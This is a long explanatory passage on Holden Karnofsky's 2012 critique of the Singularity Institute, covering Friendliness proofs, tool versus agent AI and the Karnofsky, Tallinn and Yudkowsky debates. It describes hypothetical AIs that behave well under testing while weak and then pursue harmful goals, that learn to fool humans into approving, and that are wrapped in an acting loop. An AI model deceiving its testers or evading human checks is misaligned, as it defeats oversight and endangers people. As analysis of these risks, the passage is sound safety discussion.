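# GiveWell's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute and the later reversal on AI risk

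## Who were GiveWell and the Singularity Institute, and what did they disagree about?

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded, would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a small charity working on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In May 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking project that had grown up inside GiveWell and that Karnofsky led, made those dangers one of its major priorities. Karnofsky was central to both decisions, but the second was not simply an admission that the first was wrong. GiveWell was deciding whether to fund one organisation, while Open Philanthropy was deciding whether a whole field of work deserved money.

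### GiveWell around 2011

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that would do the most good with a donor's money. Karnofsky later described the framework GiveWell used in those years as "proven, cost-effective, scalable" in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016).

GiveWell's standard was demanding. In February 2011 it told readers that VillageReach, a global health group, was the only charity for which its staff felt able to press donors to give as much as they could. VillageReach had strong evidence that its work was effective, achieved a lot per dollar, and had a concrete plan for spending more. GiveWell would still name the best microfinance charity for a donor who asked, but would not pretend that the money was doing as much good as possible. That November GiveWell (2011) announced two new top charities out of the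 hundreds it had examined: the Against Malaria Foundation, which fights malaria with insecticide-treated bednets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for intestinal worms.

GiveWell was also small, with five staff and about $5 million in donations that had followed its recommendations, according to its review of the year. All the strongest charities it had found worked in global health and nutrition, and it thought this was not a coincidence.

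An AI charity would fare badly under such a system. Evaluators could check the results of earlier programs that handed out bednets and deworming pills, but nobody had a record of preventing catastrophes from machines that did not yet exist. When a reader remarked in July 2010 that this problem did not suit GiveWell's standard methodology, Karnofsky agreed and said he hoped to broaden the kinds of work GiveWell did.

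### The Singularity Institute around 2011

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. Karnofsky's notes from a February 2011 interview with Jasen Murray and others from the institute describe its staff and finances at the time. It had four full-time employees on salaries between about $36,000 and $80,000. Yudkowsky, its best-known writer, earned the most. A fellows programme, which brought people in to work with the staff for a few months, cost about $15,000 a month. The institute spent roughly $500,000 a year in total and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel.

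The institute's representatives described their mission as making sure that "Friendly" AI is built before "Unfriendly" AI. The staff's daily work was more varied. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications. Michael Vassar, the president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research literature on subjects such as diet. The fellows were working on how to model friendliness. One of the main theoretical questions was how to build a system that can keep rewriting its own source code while keeping the same overall goal.

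The institute's representatives said they were still laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI, and that a project to build one could cost several million dollars a year once they had the theory and the team.

### The institute's argument

Three terms are central to this debate. Karnofsky used *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. Many people now use the term for something closer to human level, so the 2012 texts can mislead present-day readers. A *utility function* is a rule that scores every possible outcome, and a system that has one tries only to make the score as high as possible. This is a problem if the score leaves out things people value. A utility function that counted only cases of malaria, with fewer being better, would give a perfect score to a world with no people in it. A *Friendly AI* is an AGI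 whose utility function is reasonably in harmony with what humans want, and an *Unfriendly AI* is one whose utility function is not.

With these terms Karnofsky set out the institute's case in six steps:

1. There is some chance that an AGI will come into existence in the near future, meaning the next 20 to 100 years.
2. This AGI will probably have a utility function and will try to maximise it.
3. Its superior intelligence will make it powerful enough to reshape the world for that purpose, and humans will be unable to stop it.
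4. It is therefore crucial that its utility function be Friendly. A Friendly AGI would change the world for the better by human standards, while an Unfriendly one would essentially wipe out humanity, or do worse.
5. Unless its designers take great care to make the utility function Friendly, it will be Unfriendly, because the things humans value are a tiny part of all the things that are possible.
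6. It is therefore crucial to develop a "Friendliness theory" that helps to ensure that the first powerful AGI is Friendly. Whoever develops the theory could build that AGI, or could pass the theory on to others who are trying to.

The wording is Karnofsky's. He presented the steps as his own impression of what the institute believed, and one of his complaints was that its published arguments were too vague. The first five steps describe a danger and the sixth proposes a remedy, so a reader could accept that the danger is real and still doubt that a theory worked out in advance would do much about it. A donor to the institute also had to believe that this particular group was the right one to develop the theory, a claim the six steps don't include.

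Karnofsky's objections mostly concerned those gaps. He also disputed the second step, because he thought an AGI need not pursue goals at all and could work as a "tool" that displays options for a person to choose from. He set aside some more familiar doubts about whether AGI was close enough to matter, whether it would be as powerful as the institute expected, and whether a hostile AGI would attack humans when it could bargain with them. He conceded that if those had been the only objections, he would have found the institute's case strong enough to warrant investment.

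### Contacts from 2007 to 2011

GiveWell's founders had known about the institute's ideas from the start. In 2007 they met several people, including Vassar and Shulman, from a community that later became part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways to do good. Karnofsky wrote in Open Philanthropy's 2016 document that he had found the subject fascinating. He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and that there was no particular reason to expect its objectives to match human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, and because few people with relevant expertise had endorsed them, he thought good counterarguments probably existed, even if he did not know what they were.

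Followers of GiveWell kept asking about the institute, and in June 2010 Karnofsky answered them briefly in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post named after the institute's conference. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame many people laughed off the discussion. He did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor, but he meant to learn more and might change his mind in either direction. In the comments that August, he described "an enormous gulf" between valuing a reduction in the risk of human extinction and concluding that charities working on it were the best ones to support. In January 2012, a reader asked whether he still held these views, and he said he did.

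In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky asked the institute's representatives whether more money would let it do more, and they replied that they had no immediate plans for more funding. Recommending it to new donors was therefore not yet an option, so he turned to what GiveWell should tell existing ones. He said he agreed with many of the institute's most controversial views, including that Unfriendly AI was an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential) and that a Friendly AI, if it came first, would be astronomically beneficial. But he recorded that he was "a pretty long way from sold that you have the right team", and he had the same doubt about the approach. He wanted to see impressive achievements first. He also said that his intuitions on the technical questions did not matter much, because he knew so little about AI research.

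People at the institute later complained that Murray had represented its positions badly. Karnofsky answered that Vassar had arranged the meeting, and that Murray, Vassar and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, had all sent comments or corrections before the notes went online. The complaint has some merit on funding, since representatives afterwards told Karnofsky that the institute could in fact use more money. It matters less for the notes' account of Karnofsky's own views, because he wrote those down himself.

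The interview ended with a suggestion that he talk to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) spoke in May, partly about whether the institute's team could build tools to deal with the problem or should stick to raising awareness of it. Over the following months Karnofsky put his objections to more of the institute's supporters, and felt that none of them could explain why AGI was likely to be an agent, a system that pursues goals by acting for itself. His friends in technical fields outside that community often found his alternative intuitive. By May 2012 he had come to think that his objections were highly relevant rather than a layman's misunderstandings, and that the institute had published no clear answer to them.

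Meanwhile, GiveWell had widened its scope, so it could no longer decline to evaluate or recommend the institute simply because it worked on AI. In September 2011 GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a research arm open to any giving opportunity in any sector. GiveWell planned to spend about a quarter of its research time on Labs, and donors had already committed at least $1 million to it. Labs would publish its own rankings, separate from GiveWell's list of top charities.

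### Who spoke for whom

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell when he wrote the 2012 post. GiveWell endorsed the decision not to recommend the institute, but Karnofsky wrote that the arguments were his alone. He said his colleagues agreed with the conclusion but had not necessarily engaged with each step. He published the post on Less Wrong, an online forum about rationality where he expected everyone interested to see it, and not on GiveWell's blog.

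Open Philanthropy, which made the 2016 decision, began as GiveWell Labs, which worked in partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Karnofsky (2014) announced the new name on 20 August 2014 in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*. He explained that it was only a brand for the time being, and that all its staff formally belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. Karnofsky (2017) reported in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that the legal separation took effect on 1 June 2017. He stepped down as co-executive director of GiveWell at the same time.

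In May 2016 Open Philanthropy was still legally part of GiveWell, and Karnofsky held a senior post in both, so the claim that "GiveWell" changed its mind about AI has some basis. In practice, though, the two were largely separate by 2016, and most staff worked entirely or almost entirely on one or the other. Open Philanthropy advised a few very rich donors, looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable, and was comfortable with debatable judgement calls. GiveWell never added work on AI to its list of top charities. It went on recommending charities with strong evidence to donors of all sizes, and said in 2017 that separating from Open Philanthropy would help preserve that mission.

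Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy's process deliberately gave key individuals, himself included, major weight in choosing causes and grants. His change of mind therefore directly affected the decision, which is why so much of the later argument is about his reasoning.

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had bought the Singularity Summit the month before, and that the institute had agreed to give up its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. The institute had also handed its rationality training to a separate group and now meant to concentrate on research. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to a GiveWell (2017) page last updated in December 2025, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell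 now have separate staff, money and governing bodies, although Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on Coefficient Giving's.

### What Karnofsky concluded in 2012

Karnofsky wrote that he hoped for one of three results: that new arguments would win him over, that the institute would accept his criticisms and improve, or that it would lose some support and free the money for other approaches. His conclusions, as Karnofsky summarised them at the head of the post, were these:

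- The institute's argument for the value of its work seemed both wrong and poorly made. If people accepted it, the risk of a catastrophe from AI would probably go up.
- The institute had, or had once had, several features that he associated with ineffective organisations, and he saw no specific evidence that its people were well suited to their task.
- He rejected the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of the institute being right was reason enough to give.
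- Given the state of its finances, withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating, though he thought the case for its having some funding was stronger than the case for its having as much as it did.
- Reducing existential risk was a fairly promising area for philanthropy, and he planned to investigate it further.
- Many things could change his view of the institute, and he described the ways of persuading him that were most likely to work.

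## Why did Karnofsky think research on Friendly AI would not help?

Karnofsky had two reasons for thinking that a theory of Friendliness would do little good. If a team used such a theory to build an AGI, he expected a catastrophe anyway (his Objection 1). He also expected AI to develop in ways that would make the theory irrelevant (his Objection 3). He gave each outcome a probability of over 90%. Objection 2, that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI he called a "tool", matters here mainly because Objection 1 relies on it.

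### Launching an AGI that everyone believes is Friendly

In Objection 1, Karnofsky imagined that the institute had achieved nearly everything it hoped for. Its researchers have built an intelligence far beyond the human level and have what they believe is an airtight formal argument that its utility function is Friendly. 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people have checked the argument. Even then, Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that switching the machine on would lead to an outcome about as bad as an Unfriendly AI would bring.

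He admitted that he had no tight argument for this. What he had was a list of things that could go wrong:

- The proof could contain a mistake that the checkers missed.
- The proof could be valid, but its formal definition of safety might not match the values the programmers had in mind.
- The definition could match those values exactly, and the values could be catastrophic in a way nobody had anticipated.
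- The utility function could be fine while the AGI's model of the world was faulty, perhaps because of the assumptions it started from. The fault might not show until the AGI had already changed its surroundings a great deal.

He expected other failures that he hadn't thought of, and by the institute's own arguments even a small error would probably be fatal.

The list reflected Karnofsky's general belief that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, meaning chances to try something, see how it goes and adjust. A team that launches an all-powerful machine gets one try. He described this as placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" with no experiment beforehand.

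### The comparison with cryptography

Karnofsky took his main illustration from Wei Dai, a Less Wrong contributor who had published an attack on SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. Dai feared that researchers would prove an AI design safe and then find that the proof, or its formal definition of safety, was wrong. He said this happened often in cryptography, despite decades of research into how to do security proofs, and that proving an AGI Friendly looked even harder. *Provable Security in the Real World* (Degabriele, Paterson and Watson, 2011), the review Dai recommended, warned that attackers can get into a protocol by routes that the formal analysis leaves out.

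SSH is a good example. In 2002 cryptographers proved that a variant of its core component was secure when it used a common mode of encryption. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, by Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, recounts how another group recovered secret text from it anyway in 2009. The attackers sent a message to the server in small pieces and counted how many bytes they had to send before it reacted. The 2002 proof, like every other formal model of this kind of encryption up to then, had assumed that messages arrive whole. Developers patched the leading version of SSH, but Albrecht and colleagues later found that the patch still allowed a related attack, in which the attacker measures time instead of counting bytes. In late 2015 they also scanned the internet and found about 131,000 servers running that version that were still exposed to the 2009 attack.

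This supports Karnofsky's worry about formal definitions, since the gap in the model lasted seven years in a field where many people look for such gaps. It also supports his worry about feedback. After the 2009 attack, cryptographers built models that allowed for messages arriving in pieces, and proved newer modes of encryption secure in those models. An AGI team whose first launch went wrong would have no chance to make a similar correction.

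One reader asked Dai why he compared Friendliness proofs with proofs about encryption rather than proofs that an algorithm is correct, which seem to fail less often. Dai guessed that algorithm proofs fail less often because people can test algorithms and discard the bad ones before trying to prove them correct, and because a correct algorithm is easier to define than a secure cryptosystem. He thought Friendliness was even harder to test and define than security.

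### What the institute wanted proofs for

The institute accepted most of this. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives its own examples of cryptographic failures. In one, researchers published a digital signature scheme in 2007 with a four-page proof of a key theorem, and two years later another group broke the scheme. The proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. Even a sound security proof usually rests on the unproven assumption that some problem, such as factoring very large numbers, is hard to solve. MIRI concluded that no one can be certain of a proof or of the specification behind it, and that friendliness would be much harder to specify than security because it involves a lot of philosophy. It summarized its view as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and said that without a proof it definitely wouldn't.

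The "definitely" comes from a worry about machines that rewrite their own code. If each rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the machine's goals, the goals would have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Yudkowsky hoped that proofs would keep this risk from accumulating. In a 2005 comment that MIRI reprinted, he argued that if the underlying logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps cannot fail independently.

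Yudkowsky made the same case to Karnofsky in person in October 2013. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is a transcript of that meeting, which also included Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, and two Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. He said that most of an AI's reasoning could be probabilistic, but he wanted the core of self-modification to always work, as a theorem does. He guessed that specifying how the AI should arrive at its goals would be 10% of the work, and that the other 90% would be building the rest of the AI so that this specification survived self-improvement.

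A proof that goals are stable does not show that they are good. Yudkowsky granted this in his 2012 reply. He wrote that most goals that look plausible and can be proved stable would still kill everyone, and that safety depended mostly on proving the right thing. If Karnofsky was picturing a team that relied on proof alone, Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky's 90% estimate was too low. The reply corrects a common caricature of the institute as trusting proof alone, but it does not answer Karnofsky's objection, because proving the wrong thing is one of the failures he listed.

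The two disagreed more about faulty models of the world. In the Open Philanthropy transcript, Yudkowsky says he does not fear these. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, so it either corrects the beliefs or never works well enough to be dangerous. Nothing in the world corrects a bad goal in the same way. Muehlhauser raised an exception, an AI whose fixed rules of inference prevent it from considering some true hypotheses. This is close to what Karnofsky had described, so the danger is real, but it looks like the least worrying of his four dangers.

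### Could anyone know the 90% in advance?

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's number itself. If Karnofsky had already allowed for a great effort to choose the right theorem and for ways of catching errors in the goal, Yudkowsky wanted to know what the brilliant people checking the work would miss, and how Karnofsky could know this beforehand. He argued that human values are complicated, but only finitely so, and that the number of traps is also finite. He would be fairly relaxed about the outcome if humanity had two hundred years to work on the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong.

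This is a fair complaint about the 90% figure. Karnofsky had a rule of thumb about untested plans and an analogy with cryptography, and neither justifies 90% over, say, 60%. But the remark about two hundred years is a large concession to Karnofsky. His point was that guessing wrong would carry a penalty, and a finite problem can still be too hard to get right the first time.

In the Less Wrong discussion *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, one reader asked who had ever proposed skipping testing, and thought it would be very silly. But a test might not show how an AI would behave once it became more powerful. In the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky described an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can only get smiles by making people happy, so it passes the test 10,000 times. Once it is powerful enough, it fills the universe with smiley faces instead.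 Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because they thought an AI built so crudely would have broken down long before then.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both thought that launching a superintelligent agent was terribly dangerous. Yudkowsky thought researchers needed proofs that it was safe, because tests on weaker systems could not settle the question. Karnofsky did not think proofs could settle it, and concluded that researchers needed a kind of AI they could safely experiment with.

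Muehlhauser replied that Objection 1 depends on Objection 2. He agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added difficulties of his own. An AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic concepts, or the people able to build a Friendly AI might prefer one that made them king. But he thought that an AGI built without the effort to make it Friendly would almost certainly be Unfriendly. If a careless launch ended badly 99% of the time and a careful one 90% of the time, the theory would have raised the chance of human survival by nine percentage points, an enormous benefit from a small charity's work. Karnofsky concluded only that Friendliness theory could reduce the risk by a limited amount, and Muehlhauser said that the institute had never claimed more.

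Muehlhauser was mostly right about this. A 90% failure rate is damning only if people have a better option, and the one Karnofsky offered was tool AI. The objection could still hold without tool AI in two ways. A theory could persuade a team to launch a machine it would otherwise have left switched off, raising the overall risk even if the theory made each launch a little safer. An AI that got human values almost right could also be worse than one that got them very wrong. Readers in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* worried that such an AI might keep people alive in a world worse than no world at all. One suggested that the easiest way to build an evil AI would be to try to build a Friendly one and get the sign of something wrong. Nobody in the discussion had a good way to estimate how likely that was.

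### Why the theory might never matter

In Objection 3, Karnofsky noted that computers in 2012 already outperformed humans at some tasks, and that the list was growing. The institute's scenario required what he called a "discrete jump" from these specialised systems to a machine that was better at everything. He thought such a jump unlikely and had seen no public argument for it.

Without one, specialised AI might become so useful that people could prepare for AGI far better than anyone could in 2012 and would not need the earlier theory, or it might change the world beyond recognition. In his exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky had compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

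Even if the jump came, making the software work might also make it friendly. Karnofsky's examples were Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, and Siri, Apple's voice assistant. As far as he knew, programmers could judge Watson's intelligence only by checking whether it answered as a well-informed person would, and Siri's only by checking whether it was helpful. Engineers who work to that standard select for good behaviour throughout development. He therefore thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

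Amodei similarly suggested in 2013 that there might be some correlation between an AI being safe and its working at all. Yudkowsky replied in the Open Philanthropy transcript that working is necessary for safety but doesn't guarantee it. He also pointed out that an AI that learns what humans approve of will learn all the ways to fool them into approving. The Siri standard is fine as long as the user can tell a helpful answer from one that only looks helpful, which is least likely with a machine much cleverer than the user.

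Karnofsky still held in 2013 that more advanced tools would make the hardest problems easier to solve later. According to the agreed summary of the meeting (MIRI, 2014), Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too fast to leave time for this. Yudkowsky also doubted that people could build AIs that were both safe and extremely helpful with such problems.

Muehlhauser had answered Objection 3 differently, saying that Karnofsky had misunderstood the purpose of a Friendly AI team. Part of the team's job, he said, was to judge which research was likely to stay relevant, so it would not work blindly on one theory while the world changed. Karnofsky accepted that his criticism had less force against such a broad mission, but replied that a broad mission also gives donors fewer specific results to check, so they need more confidence in the people.

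### Long chains and many routes

Karnofsky called the institute's scenario "conjunctive", meaning that many things have to be true together for it to happen. He did not publish a breakdown, but a rough one could say that Friendliness theory helps only if:

1. AGI arrives in a jump, before narrower AI has changed everything.
2. Its designers can choose its goals explicitly.
3. Ordinary engineering does not make it friendly anyway.
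4. A theory worked out decades earlier still applies.
5. The people who build the AGI use the theory.

Suppose that each of the five conditions has a 60% chance of holding if the ones before it do. Each is then more likely than not, but the chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, which is in line with Karnofsky's estimate. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. It rises to 33% if each condition has an 80% chance and to 59% at 90%, and nobody in 2012 could tell a 60% condition from an 80% one. Splitting a scenario into more steps can also make it look far-fetched if one forgets that later steps become more likely once the earlier ones have happened.

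Muehlhauser replied that the danger from AI was disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things could cause it. An AI might improve itself explosively. Even if none did, machines that are easy to copy and modify might come to dominate the economy. Or hardware might be so plentiful by the time somebody wrote the right software that one AI could become ten billion as fast as the software could be copied. If there were four separate routes to disaster with a 20% chance each, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, and the chance of disaster would be 59%.

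The two calculations don't conflict, because Karnofsky was estimating how likely a particular theory was to matter, while Muehlhauser was arguing about whether AI was dangerous. Someone could consistently put the probability of disaster at 59% and the probability that the theory would be useful at 8%. Muehlhauser's argument therefore gave more reason to worry about AI, and to pay somebody to think about it, than to expect much from the research Karnofsky was criticising.

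Still, an 8% chance matters when the stakes are human extinction. One Less Wrong reader remarked that a 90% chance of irrelevance was a very weak argument against a group working on that kind of risk, and by itself it is. Karnofsky's argument also depended on his claim that the institute's research would do harm in the remaining cases. He thought the research would most likely have no effect, but that if it did affect the risk of extinction, it would raise it by encouraging people to build agents.

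### The objections Karnofsky did not rely on

Karnofsky set aside the more familiar doubts about timing, power and whether a hostile AGI would attack. On timing, he added that other threats might be closer. Muehlhauser answered that AI was probably the first existential risk humanity would have to face, and that a Friendly AI could then help prevent the rest.

On power, Tallinn had already told Karnofsky in 2011 that if machines were as far above humans as humans are above insects, he could hardly imagine them leaving the world much as it was.

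Finally, Karnofsky argued that even a very powerful Unfriendly AI might not attack, using mosquitoes as an analogy. Humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes, do not care about their welfare, and would like to be rid of them in at least some places, yet have not managed it. If mosquitoes could negotiate, people might well prefer to make an honest deal with them. The analogy is not very reassuring, because mosquitoes survive by breeding quickly and living almost everywhere, and humans have unintentionally wiped out many larger, slower-breeding animals. Muehlhauser noted that it is easy to kill a human, who survives only a few minutes without air and a few days without water.

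These doubts alone would not have put Karnofsky off, so he was not dismissing the danger as too unlikely to bother with. Both of his 90% estimates are about the proposed remedy.

### What became of proving it first

Steinhardt argued in 2013 that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. According to the MIRI summary, Yudkowsky held that a Friendly AI would need lawful probabilistic reasoning and a transparent utility function, and that a record of good behaviour was no substitute. Most later work on AI safety took the statistical approach Steinhardt favoured. Developers now train large neural networks on data, adjust them using human judgements, and then test and monitor them. They do not write out a utility function, and nobody has proved anything close to Friendliness for these systems. A minority of researchers still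 pursue formal guarantees. MIRI eventually turned towards policy, and readers of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) asked how confident MIRI was that an organisation built for foundational research could make that change.

Yudkowsky underestimated how much attention the problem would get. In 2013, Steinhardt said he knew of nobody working on how an AI should arrive at the right goals, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in thirty years. By 2017 several researchers, including Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, were training AI systems to learn goals from human judgements. These methods do not answer Yudkowsky's point about fooling people into approval, but they are work on the problem he thought everyone would ignore.

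Karnofsky's estimate in Objection 1 remains untested because nobody has produced a proof of Friendliness that 100 experts could check. In Objection 3, he was largely right that Friendliness theory would matter little to how people built AI. But he also expected the question behind the theory, whether a machine's goals fit with what humans want, to look irrelevant. That question is now central for the companies that build the most capable systems.

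## What is tool AI, and was it a good answer to the danger?

Karnofsky proposed a "tool" AGI as an alternative to an AGI with provably Friendly goals. The tool would work out what to do and show the answer to a person, who could follow the advice, change the question or ignore it. It would never act itself. His Objection 2 was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. If powerful tools were possible and much safer than agents, the institute was encouraging people to build the wrong kind of machine.

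### The Google Maps example

Karnofsky's example of a tool AI was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. As he understood it, the program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. The scores don't depend on whether the driver takes the program's advice, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

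He then described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user a summary of the action, its likely intermediate effects, and other actions that would also score well. Only the second step differs, so a programmer who can write the agent can turn it into a tool by replacing that step.

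Watson acted as an agent when it spoke its answers on the quiz show, but it could just as easily have worked as a tool, listing its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool and usually did, so people should expect AGI to work like that too. He also had a tentative intuition that intelligence consists of considering possible actions and scoring them. If so, a programmer could always stop the machine before it did anything.

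This would provide the feedback that he thought a Friendly AI project lacked. People could read a plan and reject it before it was carried out. They could also test a utility function by putting it into a tool and seeing what the tool recommended. A good enough tool might help them solve the problem of Friendliness, which would make the earlier work on it obsolete.

The institute's writers already discussed "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, but Karnofsky said tool AI was different. He had come across two kinds of oracle. One was an Unfriendly AI kept in a box in the hope of controlling it. The other had a utility function that made it want to answer helpfully, and he thought such a function would be about as hard to write as a Friendly one. His tool had no wants. Yudkowsky nevertheless called it a "planning Oracle". They disagreed partly about words, but also about whether a machine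 can answer very hard questions without pursuing any goal.

Karnofsky expected the objection that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that the tool would treat its data as fixed. If more data would help, it could display a proposal to collect some, and people could stop reviewing such proposals once they had seen them work as intended. He also expected the objection that AGI would come from a program rewriting itself. He saw no reason why that process could not stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool.

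### The pseudocode

Karnofsky had worked out most of this a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published their call and six weeks of follow-up emails as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, doubted the institute's whole picture of the problem, which Tallinn had compared to defusing a bomb. Amodei said that there might be no bomb, or that the things people did to defuse it might be the most likely to set it off.

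On the call, Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the effects of different actions could not simply report them. Tallinn said the calculation itself might be dangerous, because a powerful enough machine might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check an answer.

Karnofsky thought that this assumed a particular kind of machine. Computers had overtaken people at arithmetic practically overnight, he wrote, without rewriting their own code. They just followed a procedure that people understood, faster and more reliably. If people came to understand prediction as well as they understood arithmetic, they could program that too. On 18 May he sketched such a program, which he called the "Google Maps AGI":

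1. `construct_utility_function` takes what the user has typed and turns it into a way of scoring outcomes. Karnofsky said that this needed only a human's ability to understand what a speaker wants.
2. The program goes through a fixed list of all possible actions, one at a time.
3. For each action, `prediction_function` works out what would happen, using a fixed body of data too large for any person to absorb. Karnofsky imagined this function as a copy of the human way of predicting things, running on better hardware.
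4. `utility_function` scores the predicted outcome.
5. If the score is the highest so far, the program stores the action and its score. Otherwise it moves on.
6. At the end of the list, `report` displays the winning action. It breaks the action into parts and shows the predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

The program finds the action *a* that maximizes U(f(*a*, D)), where f is the prediction function, U the utility function and D the data. An agent could run the same code except for the last line, which would carry out *a* instead of displaying it.

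Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to do anything beyond what people and computers could already do in 2011. He asked Tallinn which functions worried him, and Tallinn named that one.

Tallinn reasoned that a program that predicts the world well must be able to answer any question on which a prediction depends. Its prediction function would therefore have to contain a complete general intelligence, with all the dangers people feared from one. He later called the prediction function "a rug" that the potential problems had been swept under. He also proposed a test for anyone with a seemingly safe design. They should imagine a user giving the machine an extremely hard question, such as a great unsolved problem in mathematics, and explain what guarantees that its work on the answer has no harmful side effects, given that it has powerful parts and may contain more knowledge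 of physics than people have.

Karnofsky at first dismissed this as a reasonable question for someone worried about their oracle. In June he gave a better answer. People can predict what an action would do without performing it, so a machine should be able to as well. He pictured a formula that predicts the result of an action from a description of it and some data. Computers already evaluate complicated formulas without interfering in the world.

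Karnofsky was right that a fixed formula would be safe in this sense, but he did not have the formula. A program that had to decide what to investigate and which resources to use would make choices throughout the calculation, before it reported an answer. Nobody in 2011 could show which kind of program an AGI would need.

### The loop around the tool

Tallinn also argued that a tool could be dangerous even if its prediction function worked perfectly and had no side effects. Somebody could write a short "master" program that queries the tool for data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, sends the data, and repeats. The program could be this simple because the tool would supply all the intelligence. The combination would be an agent, whether somebody connected the two on purpose or by mistake.

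Tallinn thought competition would push people in this direction. Groups with rival tools would want theirs to predict as well as possible and not sit idle waiting for a person. They could also improve it in an obvious way, by asking it for better source code.

Karnofsky agreed that the loop would probably be easy to add and that the tool would be enormously dangerous. But he did not expect developers to connect it to anything that acts until they were very confident it was safe. He wrote that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless the owner manages to hook the car up to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

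He worried more about the person using the tool. A greedy owner would not need to release it, because it could design superweapons while remaining under the owner's control. The first unscrupulous person to switch one on would probably win, even if the tool never rewrote its own code. That person would have little interest in Friendliness theory, which would slow the project down. Karnofsky concluded in the 2012 post that the right protection against such people was security measures to stop them from launching dangerous machines.

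This is a good argument against the institute's research, but it does not make tools safe. Karnofsky told Tallinn that a tool would be safe if its user had good intentions and accepted checks from other people. The same is true of many technologies. His tool would remove the risk of a machine with bad goals, but a person with bad goals could still misuse a very powerful machine.

By late June, Tallinn and Karnofsky were arguing mostly about probabilities. Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Being 99% confident in all three requires about 99.7% confidence in each, assuming the ones before it hold. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10% because the scenario contained "too many ANDs", and probably below 1% after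 considering other evidence.

Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his position but was close enough for their purposes. He thought narrower AI would most likely make the institute's work irrelevant before anyone built an AGI. He noted that each of them accused the other of relying on a long chain of doubtful assumptions, and thought they disagreed much more about how to handle uncertainty and how people would behave than about computer science. Tallinn saw little value in analysing their differences, since they had already found a concrete disagreement about how likely the tool scenario was.

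### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012) responded in June, a month after Karnofsky's post, with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but he thought that it sounded safe only because Karnofsky had described it in English, and that anyone who tried to write it as mathematics would run into the same problems the institute was working on.

#### Real planners cannot check everything

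Karnofsky's pseudocode goes through every possible action, which no real planner could do. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. Even a route planner has to avoid searching every road. Yudkowsky would have started with A*, a standard method that does this by estimating the remaining distance. If that was too slow, he would have tried a faster version that guarantees only that the route is within a known factor of the best one.

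The plan a general planner finds depends heavily on its shortcuts as well as its goal, because the shortcuts make some plans easier to find than others. Users might therefore approve of the utility function and still get a strange plan.

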